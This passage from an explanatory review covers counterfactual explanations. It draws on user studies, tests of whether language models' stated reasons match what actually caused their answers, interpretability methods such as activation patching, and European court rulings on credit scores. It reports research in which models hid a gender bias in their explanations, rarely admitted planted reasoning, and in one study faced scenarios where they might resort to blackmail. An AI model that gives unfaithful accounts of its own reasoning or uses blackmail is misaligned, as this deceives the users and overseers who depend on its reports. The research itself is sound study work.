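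Without the warning, explanations again led to stronger recommendations. With the warning, the explanation group's recommendations were weaker and did not differ reliably from those of people who had seen only the prediction. The warning did not reliably change recommendations in the other groups or answers to the other two questions.

The correction was incomplete, however. In this larger experiment, people who knew only the system's prediction also made stronger recommendations than the control group. So did people who had read both the explanations and the warning, according to the full comparisons in Tešić and Hahn's appendix. The warning seems to have removed the explanations' added influence but left some of the influence of hearing that an AI system uses a feature.

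The same wording could do harm in a bank's letter. An applicant who reads that her explanation is "only about correlations" may conclude that an income of 46 would not have got her the loan, which is false. A better warning would cover both kinds of cause: "A higher income entry would have changed our decision. This does not mean that everything in our formula affects whether people repay." Tešić and Hahn did not test such a warning.

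### Feeding an alien

In *The role of user feedback in enhancing understanding and trust*, Suffian, Kuhl and colleagues (2025) had people play a game set in an invented world, where prior knowledge is no help. Players feed leaves from five plants to an alien called a Shub, and a trained classifier determines whether the diet makes it healthier. Only plants 2, 4 and 5 matter. Using leaves takes time, players have a limited budget, and each of three planets is worth 5 points.

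A control group played without explanations. In the other two groups, players could use a Help button after a failed attempt to get a counterfactual suggestion for a better diet. One group's suggestions came from DiCE, a widely used program that searches for several varied counterfactuals close to the input. The other group's came from UFCE, which Suffian had helped to develop and which searches for the nearest workable change within limits the user sets. In this game, players in both groups could set such limits. Of 101 participants, 86 finished, and Suffian and colleagues analysed data from 70 after removing inattentive players and faulty records.

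Afterwards the players said whether each of the five plants had mattered. Both explanation groups answered more accurately than the control group. Of the results in this section, this is the closest to direct evidence that counterfactual explanations give people true beliefs about the causes of a model's output. Because players had to judge every plant, the result also covers causes that a single explanation might omit.

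Both explanation groups also scored more points than the control group. Points are weaker evidence of understanding, because players can earn them by copying a suggested diet. The UFCE group scored higher than the DiCE group but was no better at identifying the plants. Suffian and colleagues warn against inferring from good play that someone fully understands how the system works.

According to the abstract, UFCE also improved satisfaction, but the two explanation groups differed reliably on only one of eight satisfaction questions, the one about whether players had used the suggestions. On trust, UFCE players felt more confident in the suggestions and safer relying on them. All three groups trusted the game's predictions about equally, although the control group had done much worse. Each group had only 20 to 26 people, so the study could easily have missed moderate differences.

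### More control, same understanding

An applicant might learn more if she could control the search herself, for example by telling it not to change her debt. Kölmel, Becker and colleagues tested this idea in a Karlsruhe laboratory in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, published in April 2026. Their 64 participants, all students of technical subjects, spent half an hour with a classifier whose five input features were labelled only A to E. A, B and C affected the outcome. D and E were related to each other but had no effect on it, so a careless participant could mistake a correlation for a cause.

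Participants could choose among ten cases and ask for ten counterfactuals at a time, as often as they liked. One group used fixed search settings. For a second group, the computer randomly varied how readily each feature could change. The third group controlled this themselves with sliders and could also exclude features.

Kölmel and colleagues measured understanding by asking people which features influence the outcome, how the classifier would label new cases, and which change would most likely reverse a decision.

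| Group | Understanding (out of 10) | "I understand how it works" (1–7) | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed settings | 7.7 | 4.3 | 9.3 |
| Random settings | 7.7 | 3.5 | 7.9 |
| Own settings | 7.4 | 3.1 | 12.8 |

The groups did not differ significantly in actual understanding or satisfaction. But perceived understanding of the algorithm was higher among people with fixed settings than among people with sliders, who were the most frustrated.

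Kölmel and colleagues suggest this may be an illusion of explanatory depth. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil used this term for people's tendency to overestimate how well they understand complex things, such as how a lock works, until they have to explain them. Alternatively, the sliders may have made people notice how much they did not know, which would make the lower ratings more realistic. Every group received counterfactuals, so the experiment cannot show how much anyone would have learned without them.

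### Ratings and changed minds

These results show that ratings are a poor substitute for tests of knowledge. Warren and colleagues mention a similar result for an app that advised on insulin doses. People who read rule-based explanations felt they understood the system better than people who got no explanations, but they were no better at predicting what it would do. They also tended to follow its advice even when it was wrong.

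In a Melbourne project, Baron, Howe and Sonenberg compare counterfactual explanations with explanations built on the interventionist account. The measures they have announced are ratings. If people rate the interventionist explanations higher, that will show that they prefer them, but in the experiments above, people's preferences were a poor guide to their accuracy.

Explanations can also change what people do without improving what they know. Dai's (2025) doctoral thesis at Trinity College Dublin, *How People Understand Causal and Counterfactual Explanations*, reports 13 experiments with 2,756 people. Five tested risky choices, where people's typical preference depends on whether the options are described as gains or losses. When an AI system proposed the less typical choice, people were reluctant to switch, more so than when a human expert proposed it, but they did switch when the proposal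 came with a counterfactual explanation. Dai takes this as a sign that the explanation led them to consider alternatives. That may be right, but an explanation that makes people more compliant could also help a bank get people to accept a refusal made for a bad reason.

Two other experiments in the thesis compared statements about how a decision could have turned out differently with statements about how it could turn out differently in future, such as "if you earn 6,000 more, we will approve your loan". People understood a mock decision app equally well with either kind of statement, and found both equally satisfying. This doesn't show that either kind helped much. Suffian and colleagues summarise a 2022 paper by Dai and others in which neither kind improved people's performance over a plain description of the decision.

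In six further experiments, people chose between competing causal explanations. They preferred explanations that mentioned something controllable, such as a treatable disease, but they preferred simple explanations even more. Counterfactual explanations reduced this preference for simplicity. Dai did not study loans, but a loan applicant may similarly accept "your income was too low" as the full explanation because it is short.

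### Is predicting the output a fair test?

Most of these experiments measure understanding by asking people to predict a system's decisions. This is much better than asking whether they feel they understand, but a person can predict decisions well while holding false beliefs about what causes them.

In the town where everyone saves a quarter of their income, owes 30 and lives in postcode group 0, the first bank approves anyone with an income of at least 44.8, and therefore savings of at least 11.2. A resident who wrongly believes that the bank looks only at savings and requires 11.2 will predict every decision in town correctly. Her mistake shows only when someone's savings are no longer a quarter of their income. For example, if someone with an income of 40 and savings of 10 receives a gift of 2, she expects an approval, but the score is 40 + 12 − 6 = 46 and the bank refuses. A prediction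 test can reveal beliefs about causes only if it includes cases like this.

The opposite error is to conclude that someone who fails a test about other cases has learned nothing about her own. The applicant may correctly believe that her low income entry caused the refusal and still not know how the bank would treat a neighbour with different savings. Failing a test about such neighbours would show only that she lacks a general rule. The small gains in the SafeLimit experiment are compatible with many people having learned something true about John.

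Questions about changes test causal beliefs more directly, and people find them harder. Warren and colleagues cite research in which people were slower and less accurate when they had to say whether changing an input would alter a recommendation than when they had to predict the recommendation itself. A test for the loan applicant could combine several kinds of question:

| Question | What she can infer from "6,000 more income" |
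|---|---|
| Would the bank have approved you at an income of 46? | Yes |
| Would it approve a neighbour with an income of 45 and savings of 11? | Cannot tell |
| Did your address affect the decision? | Cannot tell |
| Do people with higher incomes repay *because* of their incomes? | Cannot tell |

Most of the right answers are "cannot tell", so the test would have to credit that answer and count unfounded confidence as a mistake. Warren and colleagues offered "don't know" as an option but scored only correct predictions. Answers to the third question would show how many readers assume the one cause in the letter is the full list, the error that worries Baron most. Suffian and colleagues came closest to testing this when they asked players which plants were irrelevant, but those players had seen suggestions for several diets.

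### From forty explanations to one letter

The systems in these experiments were far simpler than the models that people need explained. SafeLimit was a formula with five features, the classifiers for the Shub and the lettered features were trained on artificial data, and Tom's AI system was fictional. Using such systems lets researchers mark people's answers against a known rule, and participants have no prior opinions about the diet of an invented creature like the Shub. But a person who can work out a rule with three relevant features may be unable to work out one with three hundred. Kölmel and colleagues suspect that their task was too simple for control over the search to make much difference.

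Participants also saw many more explanations than the bank's customer, who receives one letter about one decision. The SafeLimit group had 40 examples, all close to the legal limit and each changing one feature, which is about as informative as such a set could be. More examples may help the customer too, since Kölmel and colleagues mention a 2023 experiment by Clara Bove and others in which people who explored several counterfactuals about a loan application understood the system better, and were more satisfied, than people who saw only one.

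Most participants were students or people who answer online surveys for a small fee, and none had been refused a loan, so their motivation may have differed from that of real applicants. Someone whose own application has failed may read the letter more carefully than any participant did, or may stop reading at "6,000 more income".

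## Counterfactual tests on language models

A bank could replace its application form with letters from applicants and have a large language model read them. The model could return a decision with written reasons. Anyone can still change the input and run the model again, but it is harder to tell what they have changed when the input is text. Besides asking what caused the decision, one can now ask whether the written reasons describe that cause correctly. An experiment can answer one of these questions without answering the other.

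### A letter instead of a form

Suppose the applicant writes, "I am a nurse on 40,000 a year, and I came back from maternity leave in March," and the model rejects her application. To test whether her gender affected the decision, a tester changes "maternity" to "paternity", and the model approves the loan.

On a form with a box for gender, changing the entry would show whether gender affected the answer. In the letter, changing "maternity" to "paternity" also suggests a shorter absence from work, since paternity leave is usually shorter, and makes the letter more unusual, since most nurses are women. Any of these changes could have altered the answer. Deleting the phrase about leave would remove the reference to a child along with the clue to gender, and "nurse" would still suggest a woman.

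If a letter mentioning "four months' maternity leave" leads to refusal and the same letter with "four months' paternity leave" leads to approval, the length of the absence cannot explain the difference. However, a letter has no fixed list of features, so nobody can check that everything else stayed the same. Changing the word changed the model's decision, but it remains uncertain which of the ideas the word conveys made the difference.

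*What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) discusses the general problem of when two different actions count as the same intervention. For example, developers could try several kinds of training to make a language model more honest, and researchers don't share an intuition about whether these all count as the same intervention on honesty.

Language models are also sensitive to trivial edits. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that removing a comma can change the output. Many models also choose their words partly at random, so the same letter may get different answers on different runs. A single changed answer is therefore weak evidence. The bank would have to run each version of the letter many times and compare the effect of changing "paternity" with the effect of edits that should make no difference.

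### Reasons that leave out a cause

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 which of two people was better qualified for a nursing job, a man of 54 or a woman of 26. In 100 runs, it chose the woman 74 per cent of the time. When they swapped the genders but kept the ages, skills and personalities the same, the 26-year-old, now a man, was chosen only 30 per cent of the time. The model's explanations cited traits and skills in more than 80 per cent of runs and never mentioned gender.

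To look for such omissions systematically, Matton and colleagues use a second language model, GPT-4o, as an assistant:

1. The assistant lists the concepts in a question, such as the candidates' ages, and plausible alternative values for each.
2. It rewrites the question with one concept changed or removed and the rest intact.
3. The model under test answers each version 50 times and explains its answers.
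4. The assistant reads the explanations and records which concepts they present as influential.

The causal effect of a concept $C$ in a question $x$ is the average difference between the answers before and after a change:

$$\mathrm{CE}(x, C) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{c'} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(Y \mid x_{c \to c'}) \,\|\, P(Y \mid x)\big)$$

Here $P(Y \mid x)$ gives the probability of each answer, $x_{c \to c'}$ is the question with the concept's value changed from $c$ to $c'$, and $n$ is the number of alternative values. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero if the probabilities stay the same and grows as they differ more. Swapping the genders in the nursing question gives a divergence of about 0.42. Faithfulness is the correlation between the concepts' causal effects and how often the explanations cite those concepts, so the best possible score is 1.

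| Model | Questions about social bias | Medical exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.34 |

With only 30 questions of each type, the ranking is uncertain. The 90 per cent interval for GPT-4o on social bias runs from 0.24 to 0.86.

One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale and asks which is generally incompetent. All three models almost always answered that nobody could tell, and the two GPT models attributed this to the question's ambiguity in their explanations. But when the researchers removed the information about wealth, both GPT models often chose the man who had asked for help, although the question was just as ambiguous. Mentioning wealth had helped produce the cautious answer, probably because of training against harmful stereotypes, but the explanations omitted this influence.

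Comparing the model's answers provides evidence about what caused them, while comparing those answers with its explanations tests only whether the explanations are accurate. If GPT-3.5's explanations had always cited a preference for women as nurses, they would have been more faithful, but the model would have been just as biased. A regulator looking for discrimination could therefore swap the genders and compare the answers without reading the explanations.

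The causal estimates depend on how the text is rewritten. Matton and colleagues assume that each concept can change without affecting the others, and acknowledge that their method sometimes fails when concepts are correlated. For the medical questions, they only removed information, because it is hard to judge what a small change to a clinical value implies. Removal can also be ambiguous, as in the letter about maternity leave.

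### Hints and planted thoughts

The effect of adding a hint to a prompt is easier to interpret, because the hint usually leaves the question unchanged. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested 12 reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, with six kinds of hint that pointed to a particular option. On average, hints moved MiniMax-M2.5 to the suggested answer 20.2 per cent of the time and Qwen3.5-27B 44.6 per cent of the time. The other ten models fell between these two.

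Researchers can also plant text in a model's reasoning. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tested insertions such as a thought about avoiding any mention of Lincoln. The insertions reliably changed the outputs, but the models rarely acknowledged them when asked to explain. For the most blatant insertions, Qwen3-235B disclosed the influence only 17.9 per cent of the time. Because the researchers planted one cause of the changed output, they can tell that an explanation that omits it is incomplete.

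When a planted sentence has no effect, the result is harder to interpret, because the idea it expresses may still influence the model's decisions when it is inserted less clumsily. *Thought Branches* (2025) studied scenarios in which a model might resort to blackmail or report wrongdoing. Sentences written by hand or taken from another model had almost no effect on how often it did so. Sentences that the model itself generated in the same context changed its plans more often. The handwritten and borrowed sentences tended to fit badly with the surrounding text, and the model ignored them or soon reversed them.

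### Do the stated reasons help anyone predict?

An explanation can omit a cause and still be useful. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured whether explanations help an observer predict the model's next answer. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases about health, income, employment, marketing and moral dilemmas. Five other language models acted as observers. Each saw the tested model's answer to the first case and predicted its answer to the second, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

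$$\mathrm{NSG} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

where $A$ is the observers' accuracy. If explanations raised it from 80 to 86 per cent, the score would be 0.06/0.20, or 30 per cent. The 18 models scored between 11 and 37 per cent, so every model's explanations helped on average.

After reading the explanation, though, all five observers made the wrong prediction in 7.7 per cent of cases for GPT-5.2, 6.4 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 and 15.1 per cent for the very small Qwen 3 0.6B. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men.

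Mayne and colleagues criticise tests that change one concept at a time, because a model's decision may depend on combinations of concepts and because isolated changes can produce impossible cases. When they applied Matton and colleagues' method to breast cancer records, some of the altered records were medically inconsistent. Their own test compares pairs of cases, and the second case is usually a real record that differs from the first in one or two features. The cases are therefore realistic, but when two features differ and the answer changes, it is unclear which feature was responsible. Their score therefore measures how informative an explanation is without identifying what caused the model's answer.

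The score is also weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it might seem. Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The score fell from 35.9 to 31.7 per cent for GPT-5 models and from 30.2 to 28.0 per cent for Claude 4.5 models. The models' own explanations scored higher in all five families, which suggests some privileged knowledge, but most of the benefit came from reasons that another model could have supplied.

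In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), explanations also made human participants more accurate and more confident, though the size of the benefit depended on how the researchers constructed the altered questions.

### Asking a model for its own counterfactual

A language model can also write a counterfactual explanation itself. The bank would ask the model to change the applicant's letter so that the model would have approved the loan, then submit the changed letter in a new session to check whether the model approves it. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) used self-consistency checks of this kind in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* and found that the results depended on the type of explanation, the model and the task.

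There are endless ways to rewrite a letter, so nobody can check that a given edit is the smallest one that changes the model's answer. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by using descriptions with two to four features, such as a person's age and education. They ran each model on every possible combination of values, between 1,600 and 1,936 per task, so they knew which change was the smallest. The tasks were to predict whether someone earned over $50,000, whether a house cost over $1.5 million and whether a patient had heart disease.

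Seven models, including GPT-4.1, o3, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Llama 3.3 70B, were asked for counterfactuals, first with no limit on the size of the edit and then with instructions to make the smallest edit. Excess distance is how much farther than necessary a working edit went, as a fraction of the largest distance in the data.

| Result | Any edit | Smallest edit |
|---|---|---|
| Edits that changed the answer, income task, average of seven models | 97% | 36% |
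| Excess distance for o3 (income, houses, heart disease) | 0.16, 0.42, 0.50 | 0.02, 0.01, 0.02 |
| Edits that were exactly the closest, average of all models and tasks | 2.9% | 14.9% |

Without a restriction, the models changed more than they needed to. When asked how a cheaper house could have passed $1.5 million, o3 answered 46 per cent of the time with the largest house in the data, which had five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet. The equivalent advice to the loan applicant would be to have an income of 99, savings of 99, no debt and an address in group 1. This would get her the loan, but unnecessary changes can include features that made no difference to the decision. When the models tried to make the smallest edit, they usually changed too little. For example, they might have told the applicant that an income of 42 would be enough, when she needs 46.

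Looking for the reason, Mayne and colleagues examined 30 samples of reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 70B and found no attempt to predict its own answer. The model reasoned as if some external model would make the decision. Explicit instructions to predict itself raised its success rate only from 21.4 to 23.3 per cent. Arithmetic was not the main obstacle, since o3 picked the closest of four options in all of 1,000 trials. Unstable answers were not the main obstacle either, since 91.4 per cent of Llama 3.3 70B's failed edits failed under all 50 wordings of the income question. All seven models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may do better, although the more capable of the seven had no clear advantage.

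On ordinary text, larger models seem to do much better than smaller ones. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models to make minimal edits to film reviews that would reverse the models' own judgement of whether the review was positive. With the basic prompt, the smallest Llama model's edits worked 3 per cent of the time and the largest model's 82 per cent. For Qwen, the figures were 17 and 94 per cent. Across all their settings, each doubling in model size was associated with a rise of about 12 percentage points in the success rate.

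Kalyvas and colleagues infer that larger models are better at locating the evidence behind their own decisions. A simpler explanation is that a model that understands English can turn a bad review into a good one without knowing anything particular about itself. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could test whether a model's own edits reverse its judgement more often than another model's edits do. Film reviews also make it hard to notice when a model changes more than it needs to. In the paper's sample prompt, the model replaces "dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience" with "engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising". This reverses the judgement, but researchers would have to restore the old phrases one at a time to learn which of them mattered.

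Kalyvas and colleagues also asked the models to list the decisive words first and then change only those. In most settings, this produced smaller edits that overlapped more with the passages people had marked as important. But the edits did not work more reliably. With the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the success rate on film reviews fell from 92 to 82 per cent, while the share of edits in marked passages rose from 43 to 60 per cent. Edits that look more sensible to people can therefore describe the model's behaviour less accurately.

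If a model's proposed edit changes its output as predicted in a new session, the edit is as good a counterfactual as one found by a search program, and it shows that the edited passage as a whole was a cause. A failed edit shows only that the model wrongly predicted its own output, and the feature named in the edit may still be a cause. Income, for example, is a cause of the applicant's rejection even if her letter wrongly states that an income of 42 would have been enough.

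### Swapping internal states

Researchers with access to a model's internals can look for the internal causes of its answer without relying on what it writes about itself. The basic technique is activation patching, which Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, explains with an example. After "The manager", a model should predict "is", and after "The managers", it should predict "are". Researchers run the model on the plural phrase and record the activity of one component. They then run it on the singular phrase, replacing that component's activity with the recording. If the prediction shifts towards "are", the component carries information about grammatical number that affects the output.

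*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) reports an experiment on GPT-2 Small, a language model with 144 attention heads, the components that move information between words. The model has to complete a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone. The experiment runs the model on a corrupted version of the prompt and restores the activity of selected heads from the normal run. Restoring 13 heads recovered about 97 per cent of the model's normal preference for "Mary", and restoring only three recovered 96 per cent. These heads therefore strongly affect the answer, but these results don't show what the heads compute.

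To study what they compute, researchers use causal abstraction, which compares the network with a simpler causal model. Imagine that the first bank replaces its formula with a neural network that makes the same decisions. A researcher suspects that the network first adds income and savings, and only then takes debt and postcode into account. She can test this with two refused customers in postcode group 0:

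| | Income + savings | Debt | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | 40 + 10 = 50 | 30 | 44 | refuse |
| Other customer | 30 + 36 = 66 | 90 | 48 | refuse |
| Applicant with the other customer's sum | 66 | 30 | 60 | approve |

She runs the network on the applicant's data, but replaces the part of its internal state that she thinks holds the sum with the corresponding part from the other customer's run. If her hypothesis is right, the network should now approve the applicant, although it refuses both customers without the replacement. This replacement is called an interchange intervention. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, defines interchange intervention accuracy as the proportion of such tests in which the network's output matches the simpler model's prediction.

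The sum may be spread across several units. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes how a program can search for it. The program rotates the network's internal state, swaps part of the rotated state, and rotates it back. It adjusts the rotation to make the outputs match the hypothesis as closely as possible, without changing the network or the hypothesis.

A simpler causal model often matches a language model on only some of the tests. If it passes 70 per cent of them, that average doesn't show whether it is mostly right or completely misleading, since it might be right about some inputs and wrong about others. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) addresses this by assigning different causal models to different inputs. At accuracies of 90 per cent and above, the combination covered more inputs than any single model did, but researchers still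 have to make claims about fewer inputs to get higher accuracy.

### Components that hide one another

Researchers usually test a component's importance by disabling it and checking whether the output changes. Mueller warns that this misses causes when a network has backups. Some attention heads do little until another head fails, then take over its work. Disabling the main head may therefore change little, and disabling only the backup changes nothing because the main head is still working. A researcher could conclude from either result that the disabled head is irrelevant.

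How serious the error is depends on the question. An idle backup did not cause this particular output, just as Billy's rock did not break the window. But a developer who disables the main head to remove an unwanted behaviour will find that the backup still produces it. Mueller recommends activating components as well as disabling them, and testing them in combination. Testing every combination is impossible, since even 144 heads have about 2 × 10⁴³ combinations.

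Two components could also each be sufficient at the same time, with neither suppressing the other. Mueller writes that nobody had yet demonstrated this in large language models. The effects of several components usually add up, so disabling one still has a measurable effect.

One component can also affect a second, and the second can affect the answer, without the first affecting the answer. For example, a hiker ducks because a boulder is rolling towards her, and she survives because she ducks, but she would also have survived without the boulder. A search that keeps only components with an effect on the answer would miss the first component. Mueller found such a gap in an earlier analysis of Pythia 70M, a small language model that can continue a numbered list. The analysis had identified an internal feature that promotes the next number, but not what activates that feature. Mueller measured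 effects on the feature instead of on the final answer, and found earlier features that detect individual numbers and then increasing sequences.

### Several causal models of one network

Even a perfect match does not show that a causal model is the only correct one. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with their circuit of three gates. Two gates each check whether a pair of inputs is equal, and the third compares their results. In an alternative description, one variable still records whether the first pair is equal, but the other holds the circuit's final answer, which the output copies. Anyone who knows the values in one description can calculate those in the other, because the second pair is equal exactly when the first variable equals the final answer.

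Interventions also translate between the two descriptions. Forcing the second gate to output a match corresponds, in the alternative description, to making the second variable copy the first. Both descriptions therefore predict the effects of these interventions correctly, but they differ on whether anything in the circuit represents a match between the last two inputs. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* similarly argues that a system has no unique causal representation, so the researcher could show that "income plus savings" is a correct intermediate variable in the loan network, but not that it is the only one.

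### Which interventions the score covers

Interchange intervention accuracy is an average over the inputs and swaps tested, so a different choice of tests can give a different score. Asiaee demonstrates this with a small network that recognises images of handwritten digits. One method compressed a layer of 512 units to 256, and Asiaee tested whether the compressed network responded to swaps as the original did. The two networks agreed in 98.4 per cent of tests when each unit had a 10 per cent chance of being swapped, but in only 55.9 per cent when the chance was 50 per cent.

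Neither figure is wrong, but "98 per cent faithful" is incomplete unless the researcher adds that the swaps were mild. Asiaee therefore requires every score to come with a stated distribution of inputs and interventions:

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{(X, I) \sim \mathcal{D} \times \Pi}\big[\,Y(X, I)\,\big]$$

Here $X$ is an input drawn from the distribution $\mathcal{D}$, $I$ is an intervention drawn from $\Pi$, and $Y$ is the result of one test on a scale from 0 to 1. The method estimates $\theta$ with an interval that stays valid however often the researcher checks the results and whenever she stops. Ordinary intervals lose their guarantee if she stops as soon as the results look good. She may also test swaps that seem likely to fail more often, as long as she compensates by giving them less weight in the average.

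For the 13 heads in GPT-2 Small, 102 tests were enough to establish a recovery of at least 90 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, while a simpler type of interval needed 1,875. Needing fewer tests makes it practical to report the uncertainty, but Asiaee acknowledges that even a precise score cannot show whether an abstraction captures the right causal structure.

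## Counterfactual explanations of credit decisions in law

A refused applicant usually can't run the bank's model, so what she learns depends largely on what the law requires the bank to tell her. European and American law both require some explanation of a refusal. In 2025 the EU's highest court suggested that a counterfactual explanation might be enough.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) case began when a mobile phone operator refused a woman known as CK a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy enough. CK demanded an explanation under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about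 them.

The agency told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The information it sent her, including a score, suggested that her credit was very good. The agency refused to reveal more, citing trade secrets. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was insufficient. The agency still told CK nothing new, but the City of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling.

CK went to court again, and the judges asked an expert what information the agency had to give her. He listed her data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The agency would also have to list the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this. The judges then asked the Court of Justice what "meaningful information" must contain, and whether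 it must enable CK to contest the decision and verify that the information is accurate.

### What the Court of Justice required

The Court of Justice of the European Union answered that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. She must be able to understand which of her data the agency used and, according to the court's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), how it used them.

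The Court added that the Vienna judges could find it sufficient to tell her the "extent to which a variation" in her data "would have led to a different result". This comes close to endorsing counterfactual explanations, but only as an option, and the formal ruling does not mention this option.

The sentence is also ambiguous. It could mean that the explanation must state how large a change would have reversed the decision, as in "6,000 more income", or how much a given change would have moved the score, as in "each extra 1,000 of income adds a point". It is also unclear whether the explanation must cover every piece of data or just one. The loan applicant's letter might be enough on the most lenient reading, but it fails the requirement that she understand which of her data the bank used, because it doesn't mention her savings, debt and address. A letter that listed all four entries and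 then gave the counterfactual would be much more likely to meet the requirements.

The words "actually applied" mean that an explanation must identify what caused the model to produce the score. If an agency attributed a score to someone's age when it depended on her address, the explanation would fail, however plausible it sounded. The judgment does not require proof of causes in the world, so Dun & Bradstreet need not show that living at a certain address makes anyone less likely to pay a phone bill.

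The Court holds that the main purpose of the explanation is to let people express their view of an automated decision and contest it. This can be hard, as in CK's case, where the agency's account of her credit contradicted the refusal. The Court required the agency to explain the discrepancy, but it did not adopt the expert's list or require an explanation that CK could verify herself. If an agency claims that the information contains trade secrets, it must give that information to a regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see. A judge who has the formula can check a counterfactual by calculating the score, but CK may have to trust the agency.

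### The score without each piece of data

Two weeks after the judgment, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), Austria's data protection authority, wrote to the trade association for financial service providers that it would apply a high standard. It said that a general description of scoring would probably not be enough and that explanations had to concern the individual case. It repeated the suggestion about variations in the data, again as an option for companies.

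In LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), a regional court in Bavaria turned the suggestion into an order. A woman had applied to several banks for small consumer loans, typically of €2,500 or €3,000, and all of them had refused her. The court ordered SCHUFA, Germany's dominant credit agency, to tell her what her score would have been if each piece of data it had used were left out in turn. If leaving out several similar pieces of data one at a time makes no difference, SCHUFA must give the score without the whole group.

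The rule about groups addresses overdetermination, for example when either of two unpaid bills is enough to give someone the worst possible score. But the rule covers only data of a similar kind. If P's short contract and his ethnicity are each enough for a system to refuse him, each would still appear to make no difference.

The first bank could follow the order by leaving out one term of its formula at a time:

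| Entry left out | Applicant's score |
|---|---|
| None | 44 |
| Income | 4 |
| Savings | 34 |
| Debt | 50 |
| Postcode group | 44 |

She would learn that she would have got the loan without her debt, which the letter about income does not mention. But she would also conclude that her address made no difference, although an address in group 1 would have raised her score to 54. She would conclude this only because the bank gave her group the number 0. The bank could write the same rule by giving everybody 10 points and deducting 10 from customers in her group. Every customer's score would stay the same, but leaving out her postcode would now give 54. With a neural network, somebody would also have to choose a replacement for the missing value.

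The Bayreuth judges preferred this format to a formula because it helps people avoid behaviour that lowers their score. Their argument is based on recourse, whereas the Court of Justice had put contesting the decision first.

According to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*, a court in Wiesbaden said in late 2025 that SCHUFA must rank the factors in a person's score by their influence, explain how changes to them would alter the score, and say why such data predict creditworthiness. The case concerned someone whose application for a €5,000 loan failed after SCHUFA gave the lender a score of 85.96 per cent.

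This last requirement concerns the world, but a correlation would satisfy it. In the Bayreuth case, SCHUFA said that frequent movers often miss payments or are hard for creditors to reach. The judges accepted this as a reason to count previous addresses, and nobody had to show that moving *causes* missed payments.

These rulings show that courts accept counterfactuals as explanations and are willing to order them, but not that the people who receive them understand their scores. The judges in Bayreuth found their format clear enough, but the only evidence they heard was the woman's account of being refused. If she reads that her score would have been higher without her previous addresses, she may conclude that moving makes people unreliable, just as Tešić and Hahn's participants came to recommend getting an office plant to earn a higher salary.

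SCHUFA announced a different solution in April 2025. According to PPC Land, the agency planned to replace more than 250 possible factors with twelve criteria and publish the points for each, so that people could calculate their own scores. They could then also work out any counterfactual that interested them, including ones the agency would not have chosen to mention.

### Whether the score decided anything

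A person's right to know what caused her credit score also depends on whether the score helped to cause a decision about her. The Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a credit agency's score counts as an automated decision if another company's decision about the person depends heavily on it.

The Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), Austria's supreme administrative court, applied this strictly in June. A mail-order company had looked up a man's score in 2019, and a lower court thought it was enough that such scores can determine whether customers may pay by invoice or in instalments. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned that ruling because the lower court had not identified any actual decision that affected the man.

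Germany's Federal Court of Justice considered the question on 21 October 2026. Nicolas (2026) explains in *SCHUFA-Urteil* that people can demand details of the calculation only if a company's decision about a contract depended decisively on the score. The court set aside the judgments in four cases, and a court in Dresden must hear them again, according to n-tv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026). Hesse (2026) reports in *SCHUFA vor Gericht* that SCHUFA does not have to disclose anything more for now, but that the ruling strengthens consumers' position on matters of proof.

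If a bank refuses someone credit without giving a reason, she cannot show that it relied on her score. LG Bayreuth had therefore presumed that a company that pays for a score relies on it, unless the agency can show otherwise, so the woman had to show only that the banks had refused her. This seems fair, since the banks and SCHUFA are much better placed than she is to know how the banks use the scores.

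### Principal reasons in the United States

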